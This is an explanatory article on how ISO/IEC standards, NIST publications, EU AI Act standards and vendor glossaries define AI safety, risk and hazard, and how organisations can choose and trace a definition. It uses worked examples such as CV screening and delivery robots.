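# How industry and standards documents define AI safety, and how organisations adopt a definition

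## What a definition of AI safety has to settle

AI safety is the effort to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence systems. The term appears in vehicle standards, government guides, software vendors' glossaries and the published policies of companies that build large AI models, but these documents have no single agreed definition. The differences matter because an organisation's definition determines which failures its engineers test for and which team is responsible when something goes wrong.

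*AI Hazard Management*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), uses a CV-screening tool as an example of software that has to be fair as well as accurate, so it should not treat applicants differently because of their gender. If such a tool ranked women lower for being women, that would not be a safety problem under *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, for people who draft standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a lost interview is none of these. One could count the lost interview as harm because long unemployment makes people ill, but almost any unfair decision would then be a safety matter.

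*Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, by Yoo, Noh and Cho, reaches the opposite conclusion. This Korean study, from a software policy institute and the country's AI safety institute, includes fairness in even the narrow sense of AI safety, together with explainability, robustness and transparency. A company that adopts its definition would send the rejected applicant's complaint to its safety team, while one that follows the ISO/IEC guide could send it to its lawyers and leave it out of its safety record.

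### The basic vocabulary

The ISO/IEC document, usually known as Guide 51, comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines safety using simpler terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

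A car with an automated camera shows how the terms fit together. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard object detectors recognise pedestrians with light skin significantly better than pedestrians with dark skin. The harm is injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is a moving car whose camera can miss a person. Guide 51 splits the probability of harm into three parts: how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens (the detector misses someone), and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm (the driver brakes, the pedestrian jumps back). Engineers can work on any of these parts by keeping the car off busy streets, retraining the detector, or lowering the speed, which also makes an injury less severe.

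The detector's fault is a bias, much like the fault in the CV-screening tool. In the car, the bias is a safety problem even under Guide 51, since it results in a broken leg. Asking whether a definition treats bias as a safety issue is therefore not very useful, because the answer depends on the harm the bias causes.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives and name the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. It explains that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when every product keeps some residual risk after its makers have done what they can. An AI vendor following this advice would state what its assistant prevents instead of calling it a "safe assistant".

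The definition is older than most of what people now call AI safety. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 vocabulary. ISO/IEC opened a periodical review of the 2014 edition in October 2024, and a standards shop's catalogue lists the British version, BSI's *PD ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014* (2014), as the current edition.

"Risk" needs more care than the other terms because it has two competing meanings, which Yoo and colleagues compare. The European Union's AI Act follows Guide 51 in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK product safety regulator, similarly defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. But ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which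 can be good or bad. An organisation that copies both meanings into one policy could end up listing missed sales targets alongside injuries.

People often use "security" or "trustworthiness" to mean safety. Security concerns protection against deliberate attack, theft or tampering. In the ISO/IEC wording that Yoo and colleagues reproduce, it means that people and other systems get only the access to data that suits their level of authorisation. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) breaches security before anyone is harmed, while the pedestrian detector can injure people without any attack. Trustworthiness, the broadest of the three terms, is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify. Its many characteristics include safety, reliability, privacy and accountability. A buyer learns little from a claim that a system is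 trustworthy until the seller names the stakeholders and the expectations.

### Four questions

Any definition of AI safety settles, explicitly or by omission, which harms count, which causes count, where the system's boundary lies, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Guide 51 covers only harm to health, property and the environment, and a drafter may narrow the list further, for instance to people only. Yoo and colleagues also list economic, reputational and psychological harm, and harm to fundamental rights and the public interest. The longer list covers the rejected job applicant, but it makes risk harder to estimate, because somebody has to judge how severe a damaged reputation is compared with a burn. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for discrimination and privacy, which have no uniform technical definition. Methods for measuring them exist, but people have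 to choose among them based on social and cultural values. The list of harms can also easily grow without anyone deciding that it should. Schnitzer and colleagues take Guide 51's definition of "hazard", a potential source of harm, and then apply the word to whatever stops an AI system from doing its intended job, including treating applicants fairly.

A definition also has to settle which causes of harm it covers. An accident can begin with a broken part, a system that works as designed but meets a situation beyond its limits, a careless user or an attacker. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 ties the word "hazard" to malfunctioning behaviour, so a companion standard is needed to cover a camera that works as specified but overlooks a pedestrian. Guide 51 has no such restriction. It also requires drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable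 misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples of users are elderly people, children and people with disabilities, which suggests that ISO and IEC had ordinary mistakes in mind. It is unclear whether asking a chatbot for malicious code counts as predictable behaviour in the same sense.

A definition of AI safety also has to settle what counts as part of the system. Schnitzer and colleagues separate the AI system, which is the software, from the AI application, which adds the hardware and the surroundings in which people use it. If the definition covers only the CV-screening software, a tester only has to compare how it ranks men and women. If it covers the application, the tester must also consider the recruiter who never reads past the tenth name. The choice also affects who is responsible, because Schnitzer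 and colleagues assign hazards in the software mainly to the developer, while hazards in the application need a wider group that includes experts in the field of use. The definition must also state which stages of a product's life it covers. Guide 51 covers a product from design through maintenance to disposal, whereas a definition that ends at release would miss a model whose input data drift away from its training data.

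Writers most often skip the last question, how much remaining risk to accept. The narrow definition from Yoo and colleagues calls for removing risk factors and adding safeguards so that AI systems cause no harm. Read literally, this requires zero risk, which Guide 51 treats as unattainable for any product. Their broad definition describes being "sufficiently" prepared for side effects and damage, but does not specify what is sufficient. An organisation that adopted either definition would have to set its own threshold for acceptable risk.

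Guide 51 at least makes the threshold explicit, and it sets out a procedure for reaching it:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and other people whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and assess the foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify the hazards at every stage of use, from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from each hazard.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

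Designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user, which must not replace the first two. A chatbot whose main protection is a small-print reminder to check its answers would do badly by this rule.

Guide 51 lists considerations for deciding how much risk is tolerable, but it sets no numerical limit. The considerations are the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness. An IEC vocabulary for electrical energy storage, which reuses the Guide 51 wording, adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The lack of a limit is a weakness for anyone who wants a definition to settle disputes, because two companies can follow every step in good faith,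 accept different levels of risk and both call the result safe. The problem is worse for AI products than for ladders or kettles, because society has had little time to form values about AI products that a drafter could consult.

The threshold also changes over time. ISO and IEC want it reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so an unchanged product can stop being safe. They also warn that a short accident record, or none, does not necessarily imply a low risk. This warning is quite relevant to software that has been on the market for only six months.

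### Two lineages of the term

Part of the disagreement is inherited. People came to the phrase "AI safety" from two directions, and they brought different habits with them.

Safety engineering is the older of the two. Guide 51 is a fair example of its method, which is to list the hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them to a tolerable level and document the result. The other is a research programme in machine learning. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), it grew out of worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence, and it aimed to keep such systems controllable and beneficial. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues gave the programme a more practical form. They concentrated on accidents in machine-learning systems and asked how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task,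 how to let it explore without doing harm, and how people can supervise it at scale. They treated security as a distinct but closely related field. Other writers kept "AI safety" as an umbrella term, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report also covers malicious use under it.

It is debatable how far apart the lineages are. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that AI safety research is an organic evolution of traditional technological safety research, citing their similar methods. Researchers build and test algorithms that resist bad inputs, try out agents in simulation before using them in the world, and analyse the inner workings of models much as engineers inspect a critical system. The methods are indeed similar, but the two fields do not share all their vocabulary. A researcher can report that a classifier withstands 90% of attacks without asking what failure rate the public would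 tolerate, but under Guide 51 that tolerable rate determines whether the classifier is safe.

Each lineage also leaves something out if it is taken as the whole of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts both with a plainer conception, on which AI safety is the prevention and mitigation of harm from AI. Treating AI safety as a branch of engineering excludes projects that reduce harm by other means, while treating it as mainly about general intelligence and the collapse of civilisation makes bias, misinformation, privacy and economic harm peripheral. A reader who knows which lineage a document's writers come from can often guess which of the four questions they answered with care. Engineers tend to be explicit about remaining risk, whereas writers from the research programme tend to be explicit about causes and may never mention a tolerable level of risk.

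### Kinds of document and their force

Two documents can contain the same sentence about safety but differ completely in what they require. The Directives that govern ISO and IEC technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) set the rules for the two organisations' publications.

| Kind of document | What it is for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, tests or management | Can set requirements; voluntary until a law or contract refers to it |
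| Technical Specification | A subject still under development | Can set requirements; needs a two-thirds vote |
| Publicly Available Specification | An urgent market need | Can set requirements; needs a simple majority; lasts six years at most |
| Technical Report | Surveys, the state of the art, reasons behind a standard | Cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions |
| ISO or IEC Guide | Advice on standardisation itself | Voluntary, unless a management board makes it mandatory |
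| Government guide | A public body's advice | Usually voluntary, unless a law or regulator relies on it |
| Company framework | A company's own commitments | Binds the company only as far as its own rules, a contract or a law does |
| Glossary | The meaning of words | None of its own |

A voluntary standard can become compulsory without a change to its text. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* gives the example of Malaysia, where electrical regulations mandate standards for 31 categories of household appliances. A company can similarly bind itself to a standard by writing "we comply with standard X" into a sales contract.

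The ISO/IEC Directives allow competing Publicly Available Specifications on the same subject, so two of them may disagree, but none may conflict with an International Standard. ISO or IEC must convert each specification into another type of document or withdraw it by the end of its six-year life. An organisation that bases its policy on one should note when it expires.

ISO describes Guides on its help pages as advisory documents without normative requirements. However, the Directives that took effect on 5 October 2026 allow such requirements, and ISO (2026) told its committees to expect Guides to become more important in some cases. The more important limit on Guide 51 is its audience. Its "shall" applies to people who draft standards, so a company that says its chatbot "complies with Guide 51" has misunderstood the guide. ISO and IEC do encourage manufacturers and regulators to borrow its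 principles.

Technical Reports cause a similar confusion. In the table of terms that Yoo and colleagues compiled, the ISO/IEC definitions of harm, hazard, security and trustworthiness are all attributed to one Technical Report, TR 24028. A vendor who cites "the ISO definition of trustworthiness" from it is quoting a carefully worded definition, but from a type of document that cannot set requirements.

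## How to read the definitions in ISO, IEC and NIST documents

An organisation looking for an official definition of AI safety would probably start with the international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989. It has no entry for "AI safety" or "safety". Other ISO/IEC documents define safety in two different ways, and the same product can be safe under one definition but not the other. It still makes sense to start with 22989, because it defines the things that a safety policy is about.

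### The AI vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 does not define safety in its group of terms on trustworthiness, where a reader would most expect to find it. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an undated working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards, shows which terms each of the subcommittee's documents defines. For 22989 it lists risk, reliability, resilience and robustness, but not safety. Within the trustworthiness group, the word "safety" appears only in a note to "trustworthiness", as one of twelve example characteristics. Security and privacy are in the same note and have no entry either.

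ISO/IEC 22989 has no entry for "safety", possibly because Guide 51 already defines the term for drafters of all ISO and IEC standards. A company that writes "safety as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" into a contract is therefore citing a definition that does not exist.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is something engineered to produce outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, that serve objectives set by humans. This covers both a CV-screening tool and a car's pedestrian detector. Other entries are much narrower than ordinary usage. An autonomous system, for example, must be able to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. By this definition, a driverless taxi that keeps to its assigned city and its passenger's destination is only automated, which means that it works without human intervention under specified conditions. If a policy required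 a safety review for "autonomous systems" and used ISO/IEC 22989 as its glossary, it would exempt almost every product its writers had in mind.

ISO/IEC is now amending the vocabulary to cover generative AI. The draft amendment, which one catalogue lists under the German title *Konzepte und Terminologie der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), adds entries such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", but none in the trustworthiness group. It also adds two sentences on alignment to the chapter on societal impact. They describe AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations, and "safety alignment" as the part of that effort that puts safeguards into the system and its use. The draft does not specify what the safeguards are for, so "safety alignment" could cover either a filter for insults or an emergency stop.

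### Tolerable risk in TR 24028

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), the Technical Report TR 24028, does define safety, using the Guide 51 wording, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It also copies the Guide 51 entries for harm and hazard, but not the one for risk. Its definition of safety refers instead to the other meaning of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management.

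If we follow these references literally, safety becomes freedom from any intolerable effect of uncertainty on objectives, which is odd because the definition no longer mentions harm. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool to schedule its operating theatres and aims to fill 90% of the slots. If poor forecasts leave a third of the slots empty, the tool is unsafe by this definition, even if no patient is harmed.

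Surely nobody at ISO or IEC intended this. The drafters took most of their definitions from existing standards, as is normal for vocabularies, and these two do not fit together. A lawyer in a contract dispute might still read the text literally.

A page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 labels the TR 24028 entry for safety an "early working definition now deprecated". The label has little authority, because the page is a collaboration tool that reflects the state of the standards in about 2022, and ISO and IEC have not withdrawn the report. An organisation that wants the tolerable-risk definition can cite Guide 51 directly instead of TR 24028, for both "risk" and "safety".

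### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO uses the wider meaning of risk, which fits any objective, because its management standards cover many different things, such as product quality, information security and the use of AI, and a definition tied to injury would be useless for most of these. A company with several management systems can therefore run one risk process for all of them. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page reproduces ISO's definition, with a note that it is one of the "common terms and core definitions" of these standards. Another note explains that uncertainty is a lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood.

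The two meanings are closer in practice than they look. According to another note on the same page, people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood, which is also how a safety engineer would estimate it. The definitions differ in which consequences they include. Guide 51 includes only harm, but to anyone, while the general definition includes both gains and losses, measured against the organisation's own objectives.

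This can distort a safety assessment in at least two ways. First, gains can offset harms in the score. Suppose a clinic's chatbot saves 2,000 hours of staff time a year and occasionally gives a patient the wrong dose. A risk register that combines both effects in one score may show a low overall risk. Under Guide 51, the saved time might affect how much risk people will tolerate, but it does not make a wrong dose less likely or less severe.

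The other problem is harm to bystanders. A company whose only objectives are revenue and market share would record a pedestrian's injury as a lawsuit or bad publicity, or might not record it at all.

Companies can reconcile the two meanings by using ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risks. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, lists eleven AI-related objectives that organisations should take into account, including safety, with security, fairness, privacy and environmental impact as separate entries. Once a company lists safety as an objective, an injury to a pedestrian counts as an effect on that objective, even if nobody sues. Safety risk is then one part of the company's total risk, and the company can estimate it separately using the Guide 51 definition.

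The list also suggests how to classify other problems. A leak of personal data, for example, would go through the same risk process under privacy or security, and the safety team would not have to be responsible for it.

Organisations that follow the guidance still need a threshold for acceptable risk. The European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), includes defining the scope, context and risk criteria as a step in the process, alongside assessing and treating risks. An organisation that skips this step will have a list of risks but no agreed way to decide which ones it can accept.

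It is less clear which definition of safety ISO/IEC 23894 supports. Yoo and colleagues cite it both for the tolerable-risk wording and for the expectation that a system will not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. These wordings lead to different tests, so anyone quoting "the ISO/IEC 23894 definition" should copy the sentence from the standard itself.

The simplest way to clear up the confusion over risk is to use two terms. A company can use "risk" only for the probability and severity of harm, call everything else "business risk", and write this on the first page of its policy.

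### Systems that must not endanger anyone

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (Technical Specification TS 5723, 2022) defines safety as a property that a system has if, under defined conditions, it does not "lead to a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment" is in danger. The definition does not use the word "risk". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

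ISO/IEC took the definition from a 2017 standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, and changed one phrase. The older text defines safety as the "expectation" that a system will not endanger anyone, whereas TS 5723 defines it as a "property" of the system. Under the TS 5723 definition, one accident under the defined conditions shows that the system was not safe, even if it had been reasonable on the evidence to expect no accident.

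TS 5723 covers almost the same harms as Guide 51, so the rejected job applicant falls outside both definitions. The main difference is that Guide 51 requires somebody to state a level of risk, while TS 5723 lists what a system must not endanger without setting a level.

Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots on pavements, each for 2,000 hours a year, or 400,000 hours in total. Its tests, on dry pavements in daylight, indicate one injury per two million hours, so the company should expect its robots to injure somebody about once every five years.

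Under Guide 51, we can't say whether these robots are safe until someone states a tolerable level of risk. They are safe if that level is one such injury per million hours, but not if it is one per ten million hours. TS 5723 doesn't use a tolerable level. On a strict reading, its definition makes the robots unsafe because they sometimes put a person in danger under the defined conditions, and it makes every car and ladder unsafe for the same reason. Reading "endangered" more loosely, as exposed to more than a slight danger, would require somebody to decide how much danger is slight, which is the same as setting a tolerable level of risk.

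The phrase "under defined conditions" does not solve this, because it limits where and when the definition applies, not how often something may go wrong. It also creates a gap. If the company defines the conditions as dry pavements in daylight, its robots can knock people over in the rain and still meet the definition. Under Guide 51, the company would have to consider rain too, because the procedure starts from how people will foreseeably use the product, and deliveries continue when it rains.

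TS 5723 is therefore stricter than Guide 51 inside the defined conditions, but it does not apply outside them. A company that wanted a favourable result could narrow the conditions under TS 5723 or raise the tolerable level of risk under Guide 51. An auditor should ask for the list of conditions under TS 5723, or the number set as the tolerable level under Guide 51, and who chose it.

Near misses also count differently under TS 5723 and Guide 51. If a robot speeds towards a child and stops five centimetres short, nobody is hurt, but the robot has arguably led to a state in which a life was in danger. That is a failure under TS 5723. Under Guide 51, the same event is evidence about the probability of harm. A company that adopts the TS 5723 wording should log near misses as failures, and may record many more failures than it expected.

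The tolerable-risk definition is more useful for making decisions because it requires someone to state how much risk is acceptable. The TS 5723 wording is easier to explain to staff and customers, and it can describe what an organisation protects even when nobody can yet estimate how often harm will occur, as with a new kind of chatbot. The NIST framework's wording lacks a list of the conditions and a maximum frequency for each severity of harm, but an organisation that follows the framework can keep the wording and add them.

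### The NIST glossary

NIST also publishes a glossary, which readers can easily mistake for a set of official definitions. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (AI 100-3). They began in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May and had listed about 500 by the autumn. The published guide reports 511 terms with at least one definition, of which 218 have at least two. Each term can have up to five definitions, plus legal definitions in a separate column.

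Atherton and colleagues state that their goal in the NIST glossary is to show readers how many meanings of each term are in use, not to declare one. A vendor who writes "NIST defines safety as..." and cites the glossary therefore misdescribes it, even if the quotation is accurate. Atherton and colleagues concentrated on NIST publications, technical standards and academic work, but they also drew on journalism, preprints and the glossaries of technology websites. Where they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar one. A careful reader traces each entry to its source and cites that source, and also notes the date they consulted the glossary, since NIST planned to keep adding and revising entries.

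The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* differs in that experts from both sides agreed on its definitions. The first edition had 65 terms, and the second added 13 and amended 24. The experts set some terms aside as "pending" because legislation and official documents had no fixed definition of them.

This makes the list easier to use in a contract than the NIST glossary, although the agreement behind it may be weaker than it appears. When the experts asked for outside comments, they received none on 24 of the 65 terms and took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. But they received only 34 contributions in total, so the lack of comments may just mean that few people looked closely.

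### The European standards for the AI Act

Most of these documents are voluntary. The standards being prepared for the EU's AI Act are also voluntary, but they can have a legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, and it can then cite a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited, the standard is a "harmonised standard", and a provider who follows it is presumed by law to meet the requirements it covers.

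*AI Risk Management* is the draft that comes closest to defining safety. It requires providers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work, throughout the life of the system. These are product-safety terms, and they suit the Act, which uses "risk" in the Guide 51 sense. The general ISO meaning would make little sense here, because the Act protects people who have no part in the provider's objectives.

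The draft applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider of a CV-screening tool would have to consider unfair rejections, but as a risk to fundamental rights rather than to safety. The provider can keep a narrow definition of safety and still comply, as long as another part of its risk process covers rights.

Providers must also establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but *AI Risk Management* does not specify acceptable levels. Guide 51 has the same gap, but *AI Risk Management* is meant to support a law. A provider will not be able to cite the standard as proof that its remaining risk is low enough, so it will have to defend its own criteria.

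The letters "EN" in front of a standard's number mean that the European standards bodies have adopted the text and that their members must publish it as a national standard. They do not make the standard harmonised. CEN, one of these bodies, approved 22989 as a European Standard in June 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. If a vendor offers the "EN" number as evidence of compliance with the Act, that evidence is very weak. The evidence to ask for is a citation of the standard in the Official Journal under the Act.

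### Which version governs

ISO lists the AI subcommittee's standards and projects, with a code for the stage each has reached. The table gives their status in June 2026, except for TS 5723, whose status comes from an April 2026 sales catalogue.

| Document | What it offers on safety | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | No definition | Published; two amendments in progress |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020 | The tolerable-risk wording, linked to the general meaning of risk | Published; no revision listed |
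| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Safety as one objective among eleven | Published; no revision listed |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | A system that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Current edition |

The amendment on generative AI is the one most likely to change soon. Its enquiry stage, when national bodies vote and comment, closed on 17 November 2025. A European catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. On that schedule, the unamended 2022 text still applies in December 2026, and it would be inaccurate to present the sentences on safety alignment as part of an International Standard. The other project, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, entered the work programme on 26 October 2025 and was still at that first stage in June 2026.

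ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), is easy to miss in a search because the parent committee for information technology is responsible for it and it does not appear on the AI subcommittee's list. A Singapore standards shop lists it as current.

Conversely, different numbers and years can make one text look like several. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of 22989, is identical to the international text of 2022. CEN adopted that text without modification as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023, and BSI then issued a corrigendum, normally a notice of corrections, that only changed the British number to match. A supplier who cites the 2022 edition and a customer who cites the 2023 one are using the same definitions.

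Someone who has to establish which text applies can work through these steps:

1. Find the exact reference in the contract, law or policy, including the year. A reference with a year normally fixes that edition, while one without a year normally means the latest edition with its amendments.
2. Look up the document's stage on the ISO website. Code 60.60 means published, 40.60 means that the enquiry on a draft has closed, 20.00 means a newly registered project, 90.92 means that a revision is due, and 95.99 means withdrawn.
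3. Read the national or European foreword, which should state whether the text differs from the international one.
4. Check for amendments and corrigenda, and read what each one changes.
5. Read the source line under the definition. It names the standard from which the drafters took the wording and notes any changes they made.
6. Follow every cross-reference inside the definition, since TR 24028 shows how a familiar sentence can change its meaning when one linked term changes.
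7. For the AI Act, search the Official Journal for the standard's number.

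## How to judge definitions in industry glossaries

Standards have a number, a year and a source line under each definition, so readers can trace them. Glossaries from software vendors and industry bodies rarely have all three, and a company can change its entry at any time. Because these glossaries are short and free, someone who needs a definition quickly may well copy from one. They are useful evidence of how companies use the term, but none is an authority on AI.

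### Eight definitions compared

Some publishers define AI safety mainly by the values a system should serve. IBM's explainer *What Is AI Safety?*, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, describes practices and principles for designing and using AI in a way that "benefits humanity" and minimises potential harm. *AI safety* by NordVPN, which sells private internet connections, describes a multidisciplinary field that aims to make AI systems reliable, beneficial and aligned with human values and intentions.

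*AI Safety*, an entry by the AI vendor AI Squared, covers the practices, policies and safeguards that make systems operate "securely, ethically, and in alignment with human values". Schorr (2025), writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the phrase "ethically, reliably, and in alignment with human values" in *Why We’re Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program*. The main difference is that AI Squared has "securely" where Schorr has "reliably". A stolen password could therefore count as a safety problem under AI Squared's definition, whereas Schorr treats AI security as a separate domain.

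Other publishers define AI safety in terms of harm. Credo AI sells AI governance software, and its *AI Safety* requires systems to "operate as intended without causing unintended harm" to individuals, organisations or society. Prefactor's *AI Safety* has almost the same wording but does not list who might be harmed. Enkrypt AI's *AI Safety* refers to measures that keep systems "within defined boundaries" and prevent harm to individuals or society. HITRUST, which runs a security certification, gives the shortest definition, explaining AI safety in passing as "ensuring the AI system does not harm individuals".

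The word "unintended" probably narrows these definitions more than their writers meant. If an insurer builds a tool to reject valid claims, both the tool's behaviour and the harm are intended, so the tool is safe under the wording from Credo AI and Prefactor. Credo AI also lists preventing intentional misuse as part of AI safety, which conflicts with its own opening sentence.

None of the eight definitions mentions damage to property or the environment, both of which count as harm in Guide 51. If a warehouse robot crushes a customer's pallet of glassware, IBM's "any potential harm" would cover the damage, but HITRUST's wording would not.

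The table shows which problems each publisher names in its definition or in the text that explains it. The sample is small and hand-picked, so the counts can't show how often publishers across the industry name each problem. Longer pages also have room to name more problems. IBM's is a full article, while HITRUST's definition is a few words in brackets.

| Publisher | Alignment | Robustness or reliability | Explainability or transparency | Bias | Privacy or data misuse | Attacks | Date shown |
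|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Credo AI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| AI Squared | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| NordVPN | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | none |
| Schorr | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | April 2025 |
| Prefactor | no | no | no | no | no | no | March 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | no | no | no | no | no | no | none |
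| HITRUST | no | no | no | no | no | no | none |
| Total out of 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

None of the eight publishers cites a source for its definition or states how much risk is acceptable. Four of them name at least five of the six problems, Schorr names two, and three name none. A company that copies a definition from this sample will probably either make its safety team responsible for almost every AI problem or leave the team to guess which problems it is responsible for.

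The "yes" entries under attacks need qualifying. IBM lists cybersecurity among the risks that call for safety measures and gives data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) as an example, but later on the same page it assigns protection from external threats to AI security. Credo AI includes performance under adversarial conditions in its safety list, then assigns adversarial attacks and data poisoning to security, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. If a competitor poisoned the training data of a CV-screening tool, a manager could use either page to justify sending the problem to the safety team or the security team.

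### Borrowed definitions and home-made ones

Some glossaries take their definitions from elsewhere and credit the source. A footnote in the *AI Glossary* from North Carolina's Department of Information Technology gives the March 2023 NIST glossary as the source of every definition unless otherwise noted. A reader who doubts an entry can check it there, but may still have to work out which of several NIST definitions the department chose.

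HITRUST's *Glossary additions* sets a stricter rule by naming the source within each entry and using the source's wording verbatim unless it notes otherwise, though HITRUST has altered some definitions slightly to make them more general. Many of the definitions come from the NIST glossary. But HITRUST's own explanation of AI safety, in a different document, cites no source.

The AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* uses numbers to mark entries adapted from two documents, a technical glossary from the benchmark group MLCommons and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It gives the version of each (0.5 and 1.0) and states that some of its other terms are not standard. The wording of adapted entries may differ from the original, so a company that wants to quote NIST should quote the NIST text directly.

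The glossary belongs to a guide on trust and safety, but it has no entry for "safety" or "AI safety". It uses the word "safety" in other entries. Its definition of alignment, for example, includes meeting "safety requirements", but the glossary doesn't specify those requirements. The *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026), from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), also has no entry for either term, although it covers well over a hundred others.

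So the publishers that borrow carefully tend not to define AI safety, and those that define it use their own wording. One likely reason is that the standards define "safety" but not "AI safety", so there is no obvious sentence to copy. Vendors may also avoid the Guide 51 wording because, if they promise freedom from intolerable risk, they can expect customers to ask what risk they consider tolerable.

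A source line lets the reader check a definition against the original, including any notes and conditions that the glossary left out. It doesn't prove that the definition is good, because the source itself may be weak. An organisation's own definition can also be clear without a source.

### Common defects

**A definition may state only a goal.** NordVPN defines AI safety as a field that "aims to ensure" reliable and beneficial systems. This wording can describe a research field or a department, because "AI safety" is also the name of an activity. It doesn't work in a policy that requires products to meet the definition, because good intentions would be enough to pass. Suppose a pharmacy's translation app leaves the English word "once" on a Spanish label, where it means "eleven". The app's developers no doubt aimed to make it reliable and beneficial, so it would pass despite the error.

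IBM's promise to minimise "any potential harm" has a similar problem. Taken literally, it would often mean not releasing an app at all, since that is often the best way to minimise the app's harm. Nobody at IBM is likely to want that, so the real rule must weigh harm against benefit in some way that the definition leaves out.

A quick way to test a list of risks is to ask which AI failures it leaves out. AI Squared introduces its risks with "such as" and lists "bias, data misuse, adversarial attacks, or unintended consequences", so its list has no boundary. A shop's pricing bot that applies a 20% discount twice has had an unintended consequence, so it would be a matter for the safety team. HITRUST's short definition does well on this test because HITRUST puts unfairness under ethics, missing consent for training data under privacy, and attacks under security. Readers may disagree with that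 division, but two people who apply it should assign most incidents to the same category.

**Some definitions don't say how much risk is acceptable.** For example, a hospital's transcription tool might get one drug name wrong in every 10,000 notes. At 2,000 notes a day, that is one error every five working days, and other staff would catch most of them. Enkrypt AI requires systems not to cause harm, so the tool becomes unsafe the first time an error injures a patient. It also requires systems to stay within "defined boundaries", and by that test the tool is safe if the limit is one error in 5,000 notes. Enkrypt AI doesn't say who sets the boundaries. Credo AI refers to "acceptable boundaries" and doesn't say who sets them either.

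HSCC comes closer to dealing with this in its entry on "impact classification". This classification sorts AI uses into tiers, commonly from low to critical, according to the consequences of a failure, whether people can reverse the decision, who is affected and how far the work depends on the model. The tier determines how much testing and monitoring the system needs. The hospital still would not know how many wrong drug names to accept, but someone would have to consider how much harm a wrong name could cause.

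**Some entries have no version.** Credo AI's site has two entries, both undated. The second, *Safety*, adds communities and the environment to those who may be harmed and explicitly covers loss of human control. It also omits the word "unintended", so the insurer's claim-rejecting tool might be unsafe under *Safety* but safe under the first entry. A contract that adopts "Credo AI's definition" could mean either.

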